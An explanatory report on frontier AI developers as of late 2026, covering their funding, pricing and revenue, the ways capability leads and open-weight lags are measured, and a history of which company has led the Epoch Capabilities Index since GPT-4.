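# Lead, lag and market position among frontier AI developers

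## The frontier developers and how they earn money

A frontier developer is a company whose best artificial intelligence model is among the most capable available at the time. These are general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that write, answer questions, program and increasingly complete whole pieces of work. Only a handful of companies build them. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the strongest publicly available models, while Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies are behind by varying amounts.

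The ranking of frontier developers changes often. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, from April 2026, covers about half a year of these changes. Through the autumn of 2025 OpenAI looked unbeatable, thanks to ChatGPT's head start. Then Google's Gemini models outperformed OpenAI's, and Google took some of ChatGPT's consumer market. By spring Anthropic was the favorite because its coding tool had caught on and it had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses. A week before the article appeared, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which quickly ranked among the top models on the main benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do). In the seven months since, OpenAI has released several newer versions.

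This raises the questions of whether a developer that has fallen behind can keep catching up, and whether having the most capable model wins customers and revenue. People tend to confuse the two because, in a quick retelling, the company with the best model is also the most popular one. Separating them requires some background on how companies make these models, who pays for the work, and what customers buy.

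### How a model is made

A model of this kind is a very large neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs the network over a huge amount of text and code and has it predict each next token, a short chunk of text that is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. After each batch, the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. This lowers the average of −log *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability the network gave the token that actually came next. Engineers call that average the loss and its exponential the perplexity.

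In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its models' log-perplexity, which Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If those are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability on the correct next token rose from roughly 37% to 47%. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, links the decline to new abilities: first fluent conversation, later useful coding, and below 0.8 expert-level cybersecurity and new mathematics. Nobody knew in advance when each would arrive. Log-perplexity barely moved between late 2023 and 2025, then fell in 2026 by about five times as much as in the previous three years. Log-perplexity can't be used to rank companies, because each one measures it on its own data.

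After pre-training, a network can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to do so. The developer first trains it on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader can be a person, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Much of the training that turns a chatbot into an agent, a model that carries out tasks of many steps with tools and little supervision, happens at this stage.

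All of this takes compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models. Pre-training occupies huge numbers of specialized chips for weeks or months. Post-training and failed experiments also use compute, as does answering customers after a model's release. Compute is Anthropic's largest expense. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, out of about $17 billion in operating expenses, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Developers can't always buy as much compute as they want. Anthropic told investors that it had at times asked cloud providers for more capacity than they were willing to supply.

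A developer can keep a model closed, running it on its own or a partner's servers and charging customers for every use, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download and run. The training data and code usually stay private, so an open-weight model is less open than "open source" implies. Other companies can host an open-weight model and sell access at their own price, and the developer may receive none of that money, depending on the license. In exchange, the model can reach more customers, including those who would never send their data to the developer's servers.

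### The developers in December 2026

| Developer | Current model | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, with Mythos 5.2 for cybersecurity work | Outside investors, public shareholders since November 2026, and increasingly its own sales |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol | Outside investors and its own sales |
| Google | Gemini 4 | The profits of its parent, Alphabet, mostly from advertising |
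| Meta | Muse | Its own advertising profits |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | Its parent, the rocket company SpaceX |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro, open-weight | Venture investors, Alibaba among them |
| DeepSeek | The DeepSeek V series, open-weight | High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind it |
| Z.ai | The GLM series, open-weight | Shareholders, through a Hong Kong listing |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max, closed, beside many open-weight Qwen models | Its own e-commerce and cloud businesses |

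The right-hand column matters for the first question because a developer that has trailed for a year still needs funding for its next model. Google, Meta and Alibaba can draw on their older businesses. They need their shareholders to stay patient but don't have to find new ones, and Axios cited Alphabet's cash as one reason investors became more favorable to Google. xAI now has a parent company too, SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in 2026. That was the largest listing up to then, according to *Anthropic is targeting an IPO the size of the largest ever* (Stanciuc, 2026).

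Anthropic and OpenAI funded their growth with outside capital. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026). It went public in November, selling $81 billion of shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (2026), published on the first day of trading. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) put the final total, including a private placement, at about $119.5 billion.

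Sales have also begun to cover some of the developers' costs. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent two and a half times its revenue on compute and infrastructure. By the second quarter of 2026, that spending had fallen to 48% of revenue, and the company made its first operating profit. Anthropic still had a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but nearly all of it was an accounting loss that involved no cash. The company had financed itself partly with notes that convert into shares, and as its valuation rose, accounting rules required it to record the notes' rising value as a loss.

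Anthropic's future spending commitments are a more serious worry. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, adds up seven infrastructure contracts in the prospectus and gets $630 billion, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. A month later, Parekh put Anthropic's total at about $895 billion and OpenAI's at about $750 billion. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, argues that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to earn that money back.

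The public shareholders who now help pay for this have little say. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and a trust whose trustees have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. Investors therefore probably could not force Anthropic to put sales ahead of research.

OpenAI is further from covering its costs. It spent $34 billion in 2025 against $13 billion of revenue, according to Financial Times figures repeated in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). In November 2026 it was reportedly still raising private money, $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). It plans to list its shares in 2027. In a memo, its president, Greg Brockman, made "time-discounted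 revenue" the company's main goal, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). Discounting normally means that a dollar this year counts for more than a dollar in three years.

### How the money comes in

The most direct way to sell a model is through an API, or application programming interface. A customer's software sends text to the model and gets text back, and the developer bills by the token, charging more for output than for input. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra and a quarter as much for Sol (Rojas 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). A firm that had a model read 500,000 tokens of contracts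 and write a 50,000-token report on them would pay $6 with Fable or Astra ($4 for the reading and $2 for the writing) and $1.50 with Sol.

Actual bills differ from this calculation, partly because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. OpenAI's main selling point in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* is that both models do better work with fewer output tokens. Rojas relays a company figure that Astra scored higher than its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Anthropic sells a mode that runs up to two and a half times as fast for twice the price. Large customers also buy tokens in advance at a discount. The companies compete on the terms they offer when those tokens run out, and The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* describes Anthropic as taking a hard line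 on further discounts and OpenAI as more flexible.

With a subscription, a person or employer pays a flat fee to use the app up to some limit. OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions to individuals (Plus and Pro), companies (Enterprise) and universities (Edu), and all four plans got GPT-6.2 on the day it came out. A flat fee makes the customer's spending predictable, but the developer has to cover the compute costs of its heaviest users, so it sets limits. Most people who use AI every day pay nothing, so the developer covers their compute costs too. Anthropic earned 80% of its revenue from metered sales in the first half of 2026. Much of that revenue comes from customers who have made no long-term commitment, even though Anthropic's own compute contracts run for years.

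Developers sell coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both by subscription and by the token. These agents matter to income because one request from a programmer can use many times as many tokens as a question to a chatbot. Given a task, the agent reads the relevant files, makes a change, runs the tests, looks at what failed and tries again, and at each step the model typically has to process the work so far again.

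Developers also sell through the big cloud providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing power to businesses and offer AI models in the same catalog, so a bank that already has an account with Amazon can add Claude without taking on a new supplier. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic, resell its models and supply it with computing power. Rijo counts at least $269 billion that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computing. In one quarter of early 2026, Amazon booked more income from its Anthropic stake than from its advertising business. Google also competes with Anthropic through Gemini. SpaceX similarly sells computing power to Anthropic and owns a competitor, xAI.

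Advertising is the oldest of these businesses. It is still small inside AI assistants, but it indirectly pays for much of what Google and Meta build. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. Anthropic sells no ads, and Rijo found no sign in the company's prospectus that it plans to start.

### Why the two questions are separate

In late November 2026 the best public models of Anthropic and OpenAI had the same list price and the same score on the capability index of Epoch AI, a research institute. But Anthropic's sales were running at about $81 billion a year, while estimates for OpenAI ranged from about $50 billion, in EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), to the roughly $70 billion that Parekh expected it to reach. A current capability lead cannot explain that difference, but a past one might, if customers signed up while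 Anthropic was ahead and then stayed.

The half-year that Axios described gives mixed evidence on whether better models bring in more customers and revenue. Google's better models helped it take consumers from ChatGPT. But in April 2026, within days of GPT-5.5 putting OpenAI back among the leaders on benchmarks, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its own revenue and user targets some months earlier. That might only mean that sales follow capability with a delay.

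A developer with the best model may not turn that lead into sales, for several reasons. It may lack the compute to serve everyone who wants the model. A rival's model may be good enough for the job at a quarter of the price. Buyers may also choose to spread their spending. Technology executives at several Wall Street banks told Axios that they want to offer employees more than one model, and IT departments were avoiding long commitments so that they could switch. Avoiding commitments complicates any simple theory of how a lead affects sales, because it makes customers easier to win with a better model and just as easy to lose to the next one.

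A developer can also keep competing without selling much. If Meta or xAI trails for two years, Meta and xAI's parent company can keep paying for new models for as long as they choose, and either developer could catch up on capability with hardly any customers. Anthropic, by contrast, owes hundreds of billions of dollars for compute whether or not it uses it, so a long slump in sales would eventually reduce the money available for its next model.

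## How a lead in capability is measured

A lead in capability is commonly measured in points or months. In points, it is the difference between two models' scores on the same test or index on the same day. In months, it is the follower's lag, meaning the time since the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. The follower is keeping up if its lag stays constant and catching up if the lag shrinks.

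The gap in points and the lag in time change for different reasons. When the leader releases a better model, the gap in points widens that day, but the lag stays the same because the follower's model still matches the same older model from the leader. When nobody releases anything, the gap in points stays the same and the lag grows by a day every day. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind on December 3. A three-month lag also means a larger gap in points when the leaders are improving faster, so a developer's lag can stay the same while its gap in points widens.

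### From many tests to one score

No single benchmark can track several years of progress. Epoch AI explains that bad and terrible models both score about 0% on a benchmark, and good and excellent models both score about 100%, so the benchmark can only distinguish between models in the middle. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks typically stop being useful for comparing new models within one to three years.

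The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) compares models that took different tests by linking the tests through models that took more than one of them. Suppose model A scores 40% on an old exam and model B scores 90%. B scores 30% on a newer exam that A never took, so the newer exam must be harder. A model C that scores 60% on the newer exam is probably more capable than A, although A and C have no exam in common. Researchers in educational testing developed this method, called item response theory, to compare students who sat different exams.

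Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI score), and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model should score 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly the expected score rises as capability passes difficulty. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles), have the same difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes. For a model with an ECI of 150 taking ARC-AGI, α(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6, or about 0.97, and the formula gives 72%.

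| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI is better at telling apart models whose ability is close to the benchmark's difficulty. WeirdML is useful over a wider range of ability, since raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

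Epoch uses a program to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit all the models' benchmark results. By mid-2026 those results covered 168 models and more than 50 benchmarks. The program does not use release dates, developers or compute. To get a score, a model needs at least four benchmark results that are not close to 0% or 100%. Each score comes with a 90% interval, the range in which the model's true position probably lies.

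The index's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, five points corresponded to about a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a research organization, when the index launched. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in 50% of attempts.

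New data can also change old scores. In Epoch AI's figures from May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 156.63 points, which put it ahead of every other model for two weeks in February and March. A refit a few weeks after the May figures lowered its score to 155.07, below OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, so in the new figures it had never led. A one-point lead could therefore disappear at the next refit.

Commercial influence is a smaller worry. Developers can choose which results they report, so Epoch runs its own tests and collects independent leaderboards. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, and some DeepMind researchers co-wrote it. However, Epoch owns the index and publishes the code.

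### Votes and weighted averages

Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks models by vote. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, as used in chess, in which a 100-point advantage means winning about 64% of the time. The curve relating rating advantage to win rate has the same shape as Epoch's, with a rival model in place of the benchmark. But the votes reflect what people like, including style and tone, and people can't always tell which of two expert answers is correct. Epoch leaves such ratings out of the ECI because its method needs scores between 0 and 1.

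Followers can look closer to the leaders in user votes than on tests. A chart by the investor Tunguz shows open-weight and closed models with similar arena ratings for nearly a year after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. On the test-based ECI, R1 was three points behind OpenAI's o1 at R1's release, and by November Moonshot's best open-weight model was seven points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

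The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a testing company, is a weighted average of test scores. Version 5.0.1 covers nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each worth a quarter of the score, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company chooses the tests and their weights, and the largest knowledge-work test relies partly on head-to-head comparisons by a panel of AI judges. The index is good for comparing current models on current work but poor for comparing models over time, because the company replaces tests as they stop being useful. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 dropped three benchmarks that AI companies had long quoted in their marketing.

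Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much the index version matters. It scored 55 when it came out in October 2026, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher. On version 5.0.1 in November it scored 46, according to *开放权重模型比较*, Artificial Analysis' comparison of open-weight models. For comparisons over time, the company has a separate Progress Index, which uses item response theory, as Epoch does. Raschka took his figures from that index. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compares open and closed models era by era, on the tests that mattered at the time, without using a common scale.

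### Working out a lag by hand

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, came out on June 16, 2026 and scored 152.72 in Epoch AI's table. Its lag is the time since the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high. GPT-5 Pro, released on October 7, 2025, scored lower, at 150.48. Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, was the first to score high enough, at 153.43. GLM-5.2 came out 210 days later, so it was seven months behind.

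Yet Epoch's study of May 2026 put the average lag of open-weight models at four months. GLM-5.2 came out after that study, but most of the difference between the two figures comes from how Epoch decides that a follower has caught up. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last time the leading model had been "not significantly better". It randomly resampled its benchmark results many times, recalculating all the scores each time, and counted the open-weight model as level with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. If the open-weight model's own score had to be higher, as in the calculation for GLM-5.2, the average lag would be six months.

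The 5% rule is generous because the scores are uncertain. GLM-5.2's interval (149.0 to 159.7) is almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro's (150.9 to 160.4). It even overlaps slightly with that of Claude Fable 5 (158.2 to 169.2), which came out a week before GLM-5.2 and scored eight points more. Models with overlapping intervals aren't necessarily equal, because much of the uncertainty is about the benchmarks and moves both scores in the same direction. Epoch therefore compares the models within each redraw.

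If GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5, 2026, was the first leader significantly better than GLM-5.2, the lag by Epoch's rule was about three and a half months, half the figure above. The stricter rule seems fairer for judging whether followers catch up, because under Epoch's rule a model can count as level with a rival that is very probably better. Epoch compares the average gap of eight points to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months.

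The choice of index can matter as much as the rule for measuring the lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online chart, also compares an open model with the earliest closed model that has the same score, but it uses the Artificial Analysis index. On that index, GLM-5.2 matches GPT-5.4 and is only 3.4 months behind.

### How long leads last

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, from its release on March 14, 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it on February 29, 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead at 98 days, followed by o1-mini with 96 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 84. Between February 29, 2024 and June 2026, 17 models held the top place, for a median of about seven weeks.

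These leads are for individual models, and a developer's lead can last longer. OpenAI led without a break for 194 days, from September 2024 to March 2025, because o1 took over from o1-mini.

Epoch also counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader. GPT-5.5 Pro stayed first in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 0.3 points behind, and slightly different data would have put Anthropic ahead. Counting only statistically significant changes would lengthen several leads moderately. Even so, a typical lead since GPT-4 has been much shorter than a year, which leaves a developer little time to use it to win contracts.

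### The open-weight lag since 2025

Most measurements of how far followers trail compare open-weight models with closed ones, partly because anyone can run an open-weight model. The open-weight group includes models from most of the Chinese developers, but not Meta's or xAI's main models or Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which is closed.

In October 2025 Epoch AI found an average lag of three months, or about seven ECI points. The May 2026 study found four months and eight points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. The increase is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the earlier figure is an average over almost three years, starting in January 2023, and the later one is an average over five months.

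Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that the model cut the gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. By September 1 the gap on the ECI had fallen to five points, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days, so Moonshot was catching up. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached three months earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind. Raschka requires the closed model to have matched or beaten the open one's score, so the comparable Epoch figure is six months. Open-weight models seem to have gained ground since the spring, but how much is uncertain because the indices differ.

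The best open-weight model can also be far ahead of other open-weight models. On the Intelligence Index in November, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and the next open-weight model, from DeepSeek, scored 33. A lag of two or three months therefore describes Moonshot, and most other open-weight developers are much further behind. One release can also change the gap quickly. The widest gap in the online chart is 9.8 months, at DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, while Raschka puts the lag of DeepSeek R1, released the following month, at 130 days, or about four months.

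### The lag depends on the skill

A general index averages over skills, and followers do better on some than on others. Mozilla used METR's results to estimate that open-weight models take 4.4 months to match closed ones on long tasks. Closed models' time horizon doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 4.4-month lag means closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. That is close to the doubling expected from a five-point gap under Epoch's rule of thumb.

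Cybersecurity lags tend to be longer. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested GLM-5.2 in two ways. On 70 separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and because a model may stall from losing track of a long plan rather than from a lack of hacking skill.

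These lags of four to seven months were shorter than the six to ten that AISI had measured through most of 2025. But AISI warned that they did not show whether open-weight models would match the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

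By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capability at six to seven months, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. A developer can be close behind on a general index but half a year behind on a particular skill that a customer needs.

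### What public scores leave out

Public scores cover only the models that outsiders can test. Epoch and Raschka both warn that developers may have stronger unreleased models, and Epoch notes that leading closed developers sometimes hold their best models back for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If a leader spends three extra months testing a model before release, its measured lead shrinks by three months even though its researchers are just as far ahead. A measured lead can also be too large. Moonshot was selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 12 days before it published the weights, so Moonshot as a company was 52 days behind on Raschka's measure, not 64.

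Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch says its own estimate of the gap could be too small because open-weight developers may tune harder for public tests than closed developers do. Some of the apparent catching up could therefore come from tuning, but probably not all of it, since AISI found a narrowing gap on its own cyber tests.

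The ECI does not include price. AISI compared costs at the developers' list prices. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The gap was much larger between Claude Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28. Actual hosting costs may differ, but a buyer with a task that both models can do has little reason to pay more for the more capable one.

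Artificial Analysis gives little weight to reliability. It generally scores a model by its average success per attempt, so a model that always solves the same half of the tasks gets the same score as one that solves every task half the time. A business can plan around the first model by giving it only the tasks it can do. A model that succeeds 80% of the time has only a 33% chance of getting a task right five times in a row. Artificial Analysis uses that stricter standard in a separate test of data analysis.

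A general score can also fail to measure the skill that customers pay for. Claude Opus 4.5 sold well to programmers although its ECI score was almost four points below that of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released six days earlier.

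## Developers that lost the lead and won it back

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the only companies to have held first place on the ECI since GPT-4 came out, and each has lost it and later taken it back. First place passed from one company to another nine times between February 2024 and June 2026, and a tenth time in September 2026.

### Who has led since GPT-4

The first nine changes in the table come from Epoch AI's data of September 1, 2026. Epoch had refitted the index since June, so some scores differ from its June figures, a few by about two points. The last row uses later, rounded scores from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A margin counts as within the error if the old leader's score falls inside the new leader's 90% interval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no interval because Epoch fixes its score at 130, but 130 falls inside the interval of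 GPT-4o, the model it passed.

| Date | New leader | Model it passed | Margin in points | Within the error? | Time until another company led |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 29, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | GPT-4 | 0.3 | Yes | 40 days |
| April 9, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | Claude 3 Opus | 1.1 | Yes | 72 days |
| June 20, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | GPT-4o | 1.2 | Yes | 84 days |
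| September 12, 2024 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6 | No | 194 days |
| March 25, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | o1 | 2.0 | Yes, barely | 22 days |
| April 16, 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.4 | No | 216 days |
| November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | GPT-5 Pro | 2.8 | No | 23 days |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | Yes, barely | 180 days |
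| June 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.8 | Yes | About three months |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 | Probably | Anthropic drew level by October 23 |

Six of the first nine margins are within the error, though those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro fall only a few hundredths of a point short of exceeding it. Only o1-mini's margin passes a stricter test, which requires that the two models' intervals not overlap at all. The June 2026 change is the least certain, since GPT-5.5 Pro was still narrowly ahead in Epoch's June data.

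OpenAI held first place on the index for 1,014 of the 1,183 days between the release of GPT-4 and the release of Fable 5, or 86% of the time. Anthropic held it for 124 days and Google for 45. Until mid-2026, OpenAI's rivals led for only a few weeks at a time. Most of the period was therefore calmer than the era of "perpetual upheaval" that Axios described.

The interruptions were short partly because the top score has risen quickly, by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a developer that releases nothing falls behind the trend by a little over a point a month, and would lose a two-point lead in about seven weeks if its competitors kept pace with it.

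### Google

Google's researchers published the transformer, the network design behind all of these models, in 2017. By 2022 the company had a chatbot, LaMDA, but only a limited group of testers could use it. When OpenAI released ChatGPT to everyone in November 2022, Google had no comparable product available to the public.

Google's first responses to GPT-4 scored far below it. PaLM 2-L, released in May 2023, scored 114.7, more than 11 points lower than GPT-4. Gemini 1.0 Pro, released that December, scored only two points higher than PaLM 2-L. The first Google model to pass GPT-4 in Epoch's data was the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, 14 months after GPT-4's release. Epoch has no score for the larger Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released in February 2024, so the true delay may have been about three months shorter.

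Google already had plenty of compute, since it designs its own AI chips and ran some of the world's largest data centers. It reorganized its research in April 2023, merging its two AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind, which developed the Gemini models. It is hard to say how much of the recovery the merger explains, because Google was moving people and chips onto the problem at the same time.

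By May 2024 Google was only 1.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-4o. In September 2024, however, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Google released its own reasoning model that December, but the January update still scored 6.5 points below o1. Two months later, Gemini 2.5 Pro went two points ahead. Google had reached first place two years after the release of GPT-4, and it stayed there for 22 days, until OpenAI released o3.

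Gemini 3 Pro was a clearer win for Google, raising its best score from 145.8 in June 2025 to 153.1 in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released five days before Gemini 3 Pro, scored 149.6. Google's lead lasted only 23 days. The ordinary version of GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by a quarter of a point, well within the margin of error, and the more expensive Pro version beat it by two points.

Google then fell behind. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, scored 154.6, 1.6 points below GPT-5.3 Codex. For the next seven months, Epoch scored only smaller, cheaper Google models. On August 12, the day before Gemini 3.7 Flash came out, Gemini 3.1 Pro still had Google's best score. GPT-5.2 Pro had passed that level on December 11, 2025, so Google was eight months behind. It also trailed Moonshot, whose open-weight Kimi K3 had scored 157.3 in July.

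Google then made up most of the distance with Gemini 4 Argon, which it released to partners on September 30 and to the public on October 13. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Argon scored 166, against 169 for the two leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. That was as close as Google had come since February. Argon matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which was six weeks old, so Google's lag had shrunk from eight months to six weeks. A model of this size takes months to train, so Google must have been working on it while its public scores looked worst. The lag that outsiders measured in August probably reflected Google's release schedule as much as its research.

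On another index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Google briefly came first. Linford (2026) reported in late October, in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops an AI index reshaped by hidden tests*, that a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, led with a score of 59. Artificial Analysis had just moved 60% of the index's tests out of public view, so Google is less likely to have taken the lead by tuning to known questions. By November 17, Anthropic and OpenAI had both passed Google again.

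Google has twice recovered to near the front, from much further behind than OpenAI ever has, but it has never held the top spot on the ECI for a full month.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has lost first place five times, more than any other developer, because it has held first place most often. In 2024 it regained the lead 40 days after losing it to Claude 3 Opus and 84 days after losing it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In 2025 it lost the lead to Google twice and regained it after 22 and 23 days. The fifth loss, to Fable 5, lasted longest, at about three months.

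The strongest of these comebacks was OpenAI's, with o1-mini. Non-reasoning models had been improving by about six points a year, while reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year. OpenAI's lead lasted so long because it was the first to develop reasoning models.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was gaining less from larger pre-training runs. In February 2025 it released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, 18 times as many as GPT-4. It scored 137.6, five points below o1, which was ten weeks old. GPT-5 came out that August and scored 150.0. Epoch estimates, with much less certainty, that OpenAI trained it with about a sixth of GPT-4.5's compute. Reinforcement learning was raising scores with less compute than larger pre-training runs needed.

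Gains then stopped for a while. GPT-5 Pro scored 150.3 in October 2025, and GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower in November than GPT-5 had in August. This may be because OpenAI had spent nearly three years getting more out of base models that were themselves improving only slightly. As Parekh reads OpenAI's chart, log-perplexity was about 0.91 for GPT-4 in 2023 and about 0.87 for GPT-5.3 Codex in early 2026. Log-perplexity does not capture gains from reasoning, so it can explain only part of the standstill.

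At the start of December 2025, two weeks after Gemini 3 Pro appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff and postponed other work, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 followed about ten days later. Training a frontier model takes longer than that, so OpenAI must already have had GPT-5.2 well under way. At most, the code red affected when the model came out and how many people and chips OpenAI used to finish it.

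GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI built for programming, took first place on the ECI in February 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro followed in March and GPT-5.5 Pro in April. OpenAI's best score rose from 155.1 to 161.7 in 133 days, a pace of about 18 points a year, which is faster than the trend. By April, Axios was reporting that Codex had rapidly closed the gap with Anthropic's Claude Code.

Anthropic's Fable 5 narrowly passed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in June. OpenAI responded in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 161.1, a point and a half below Fable 5.

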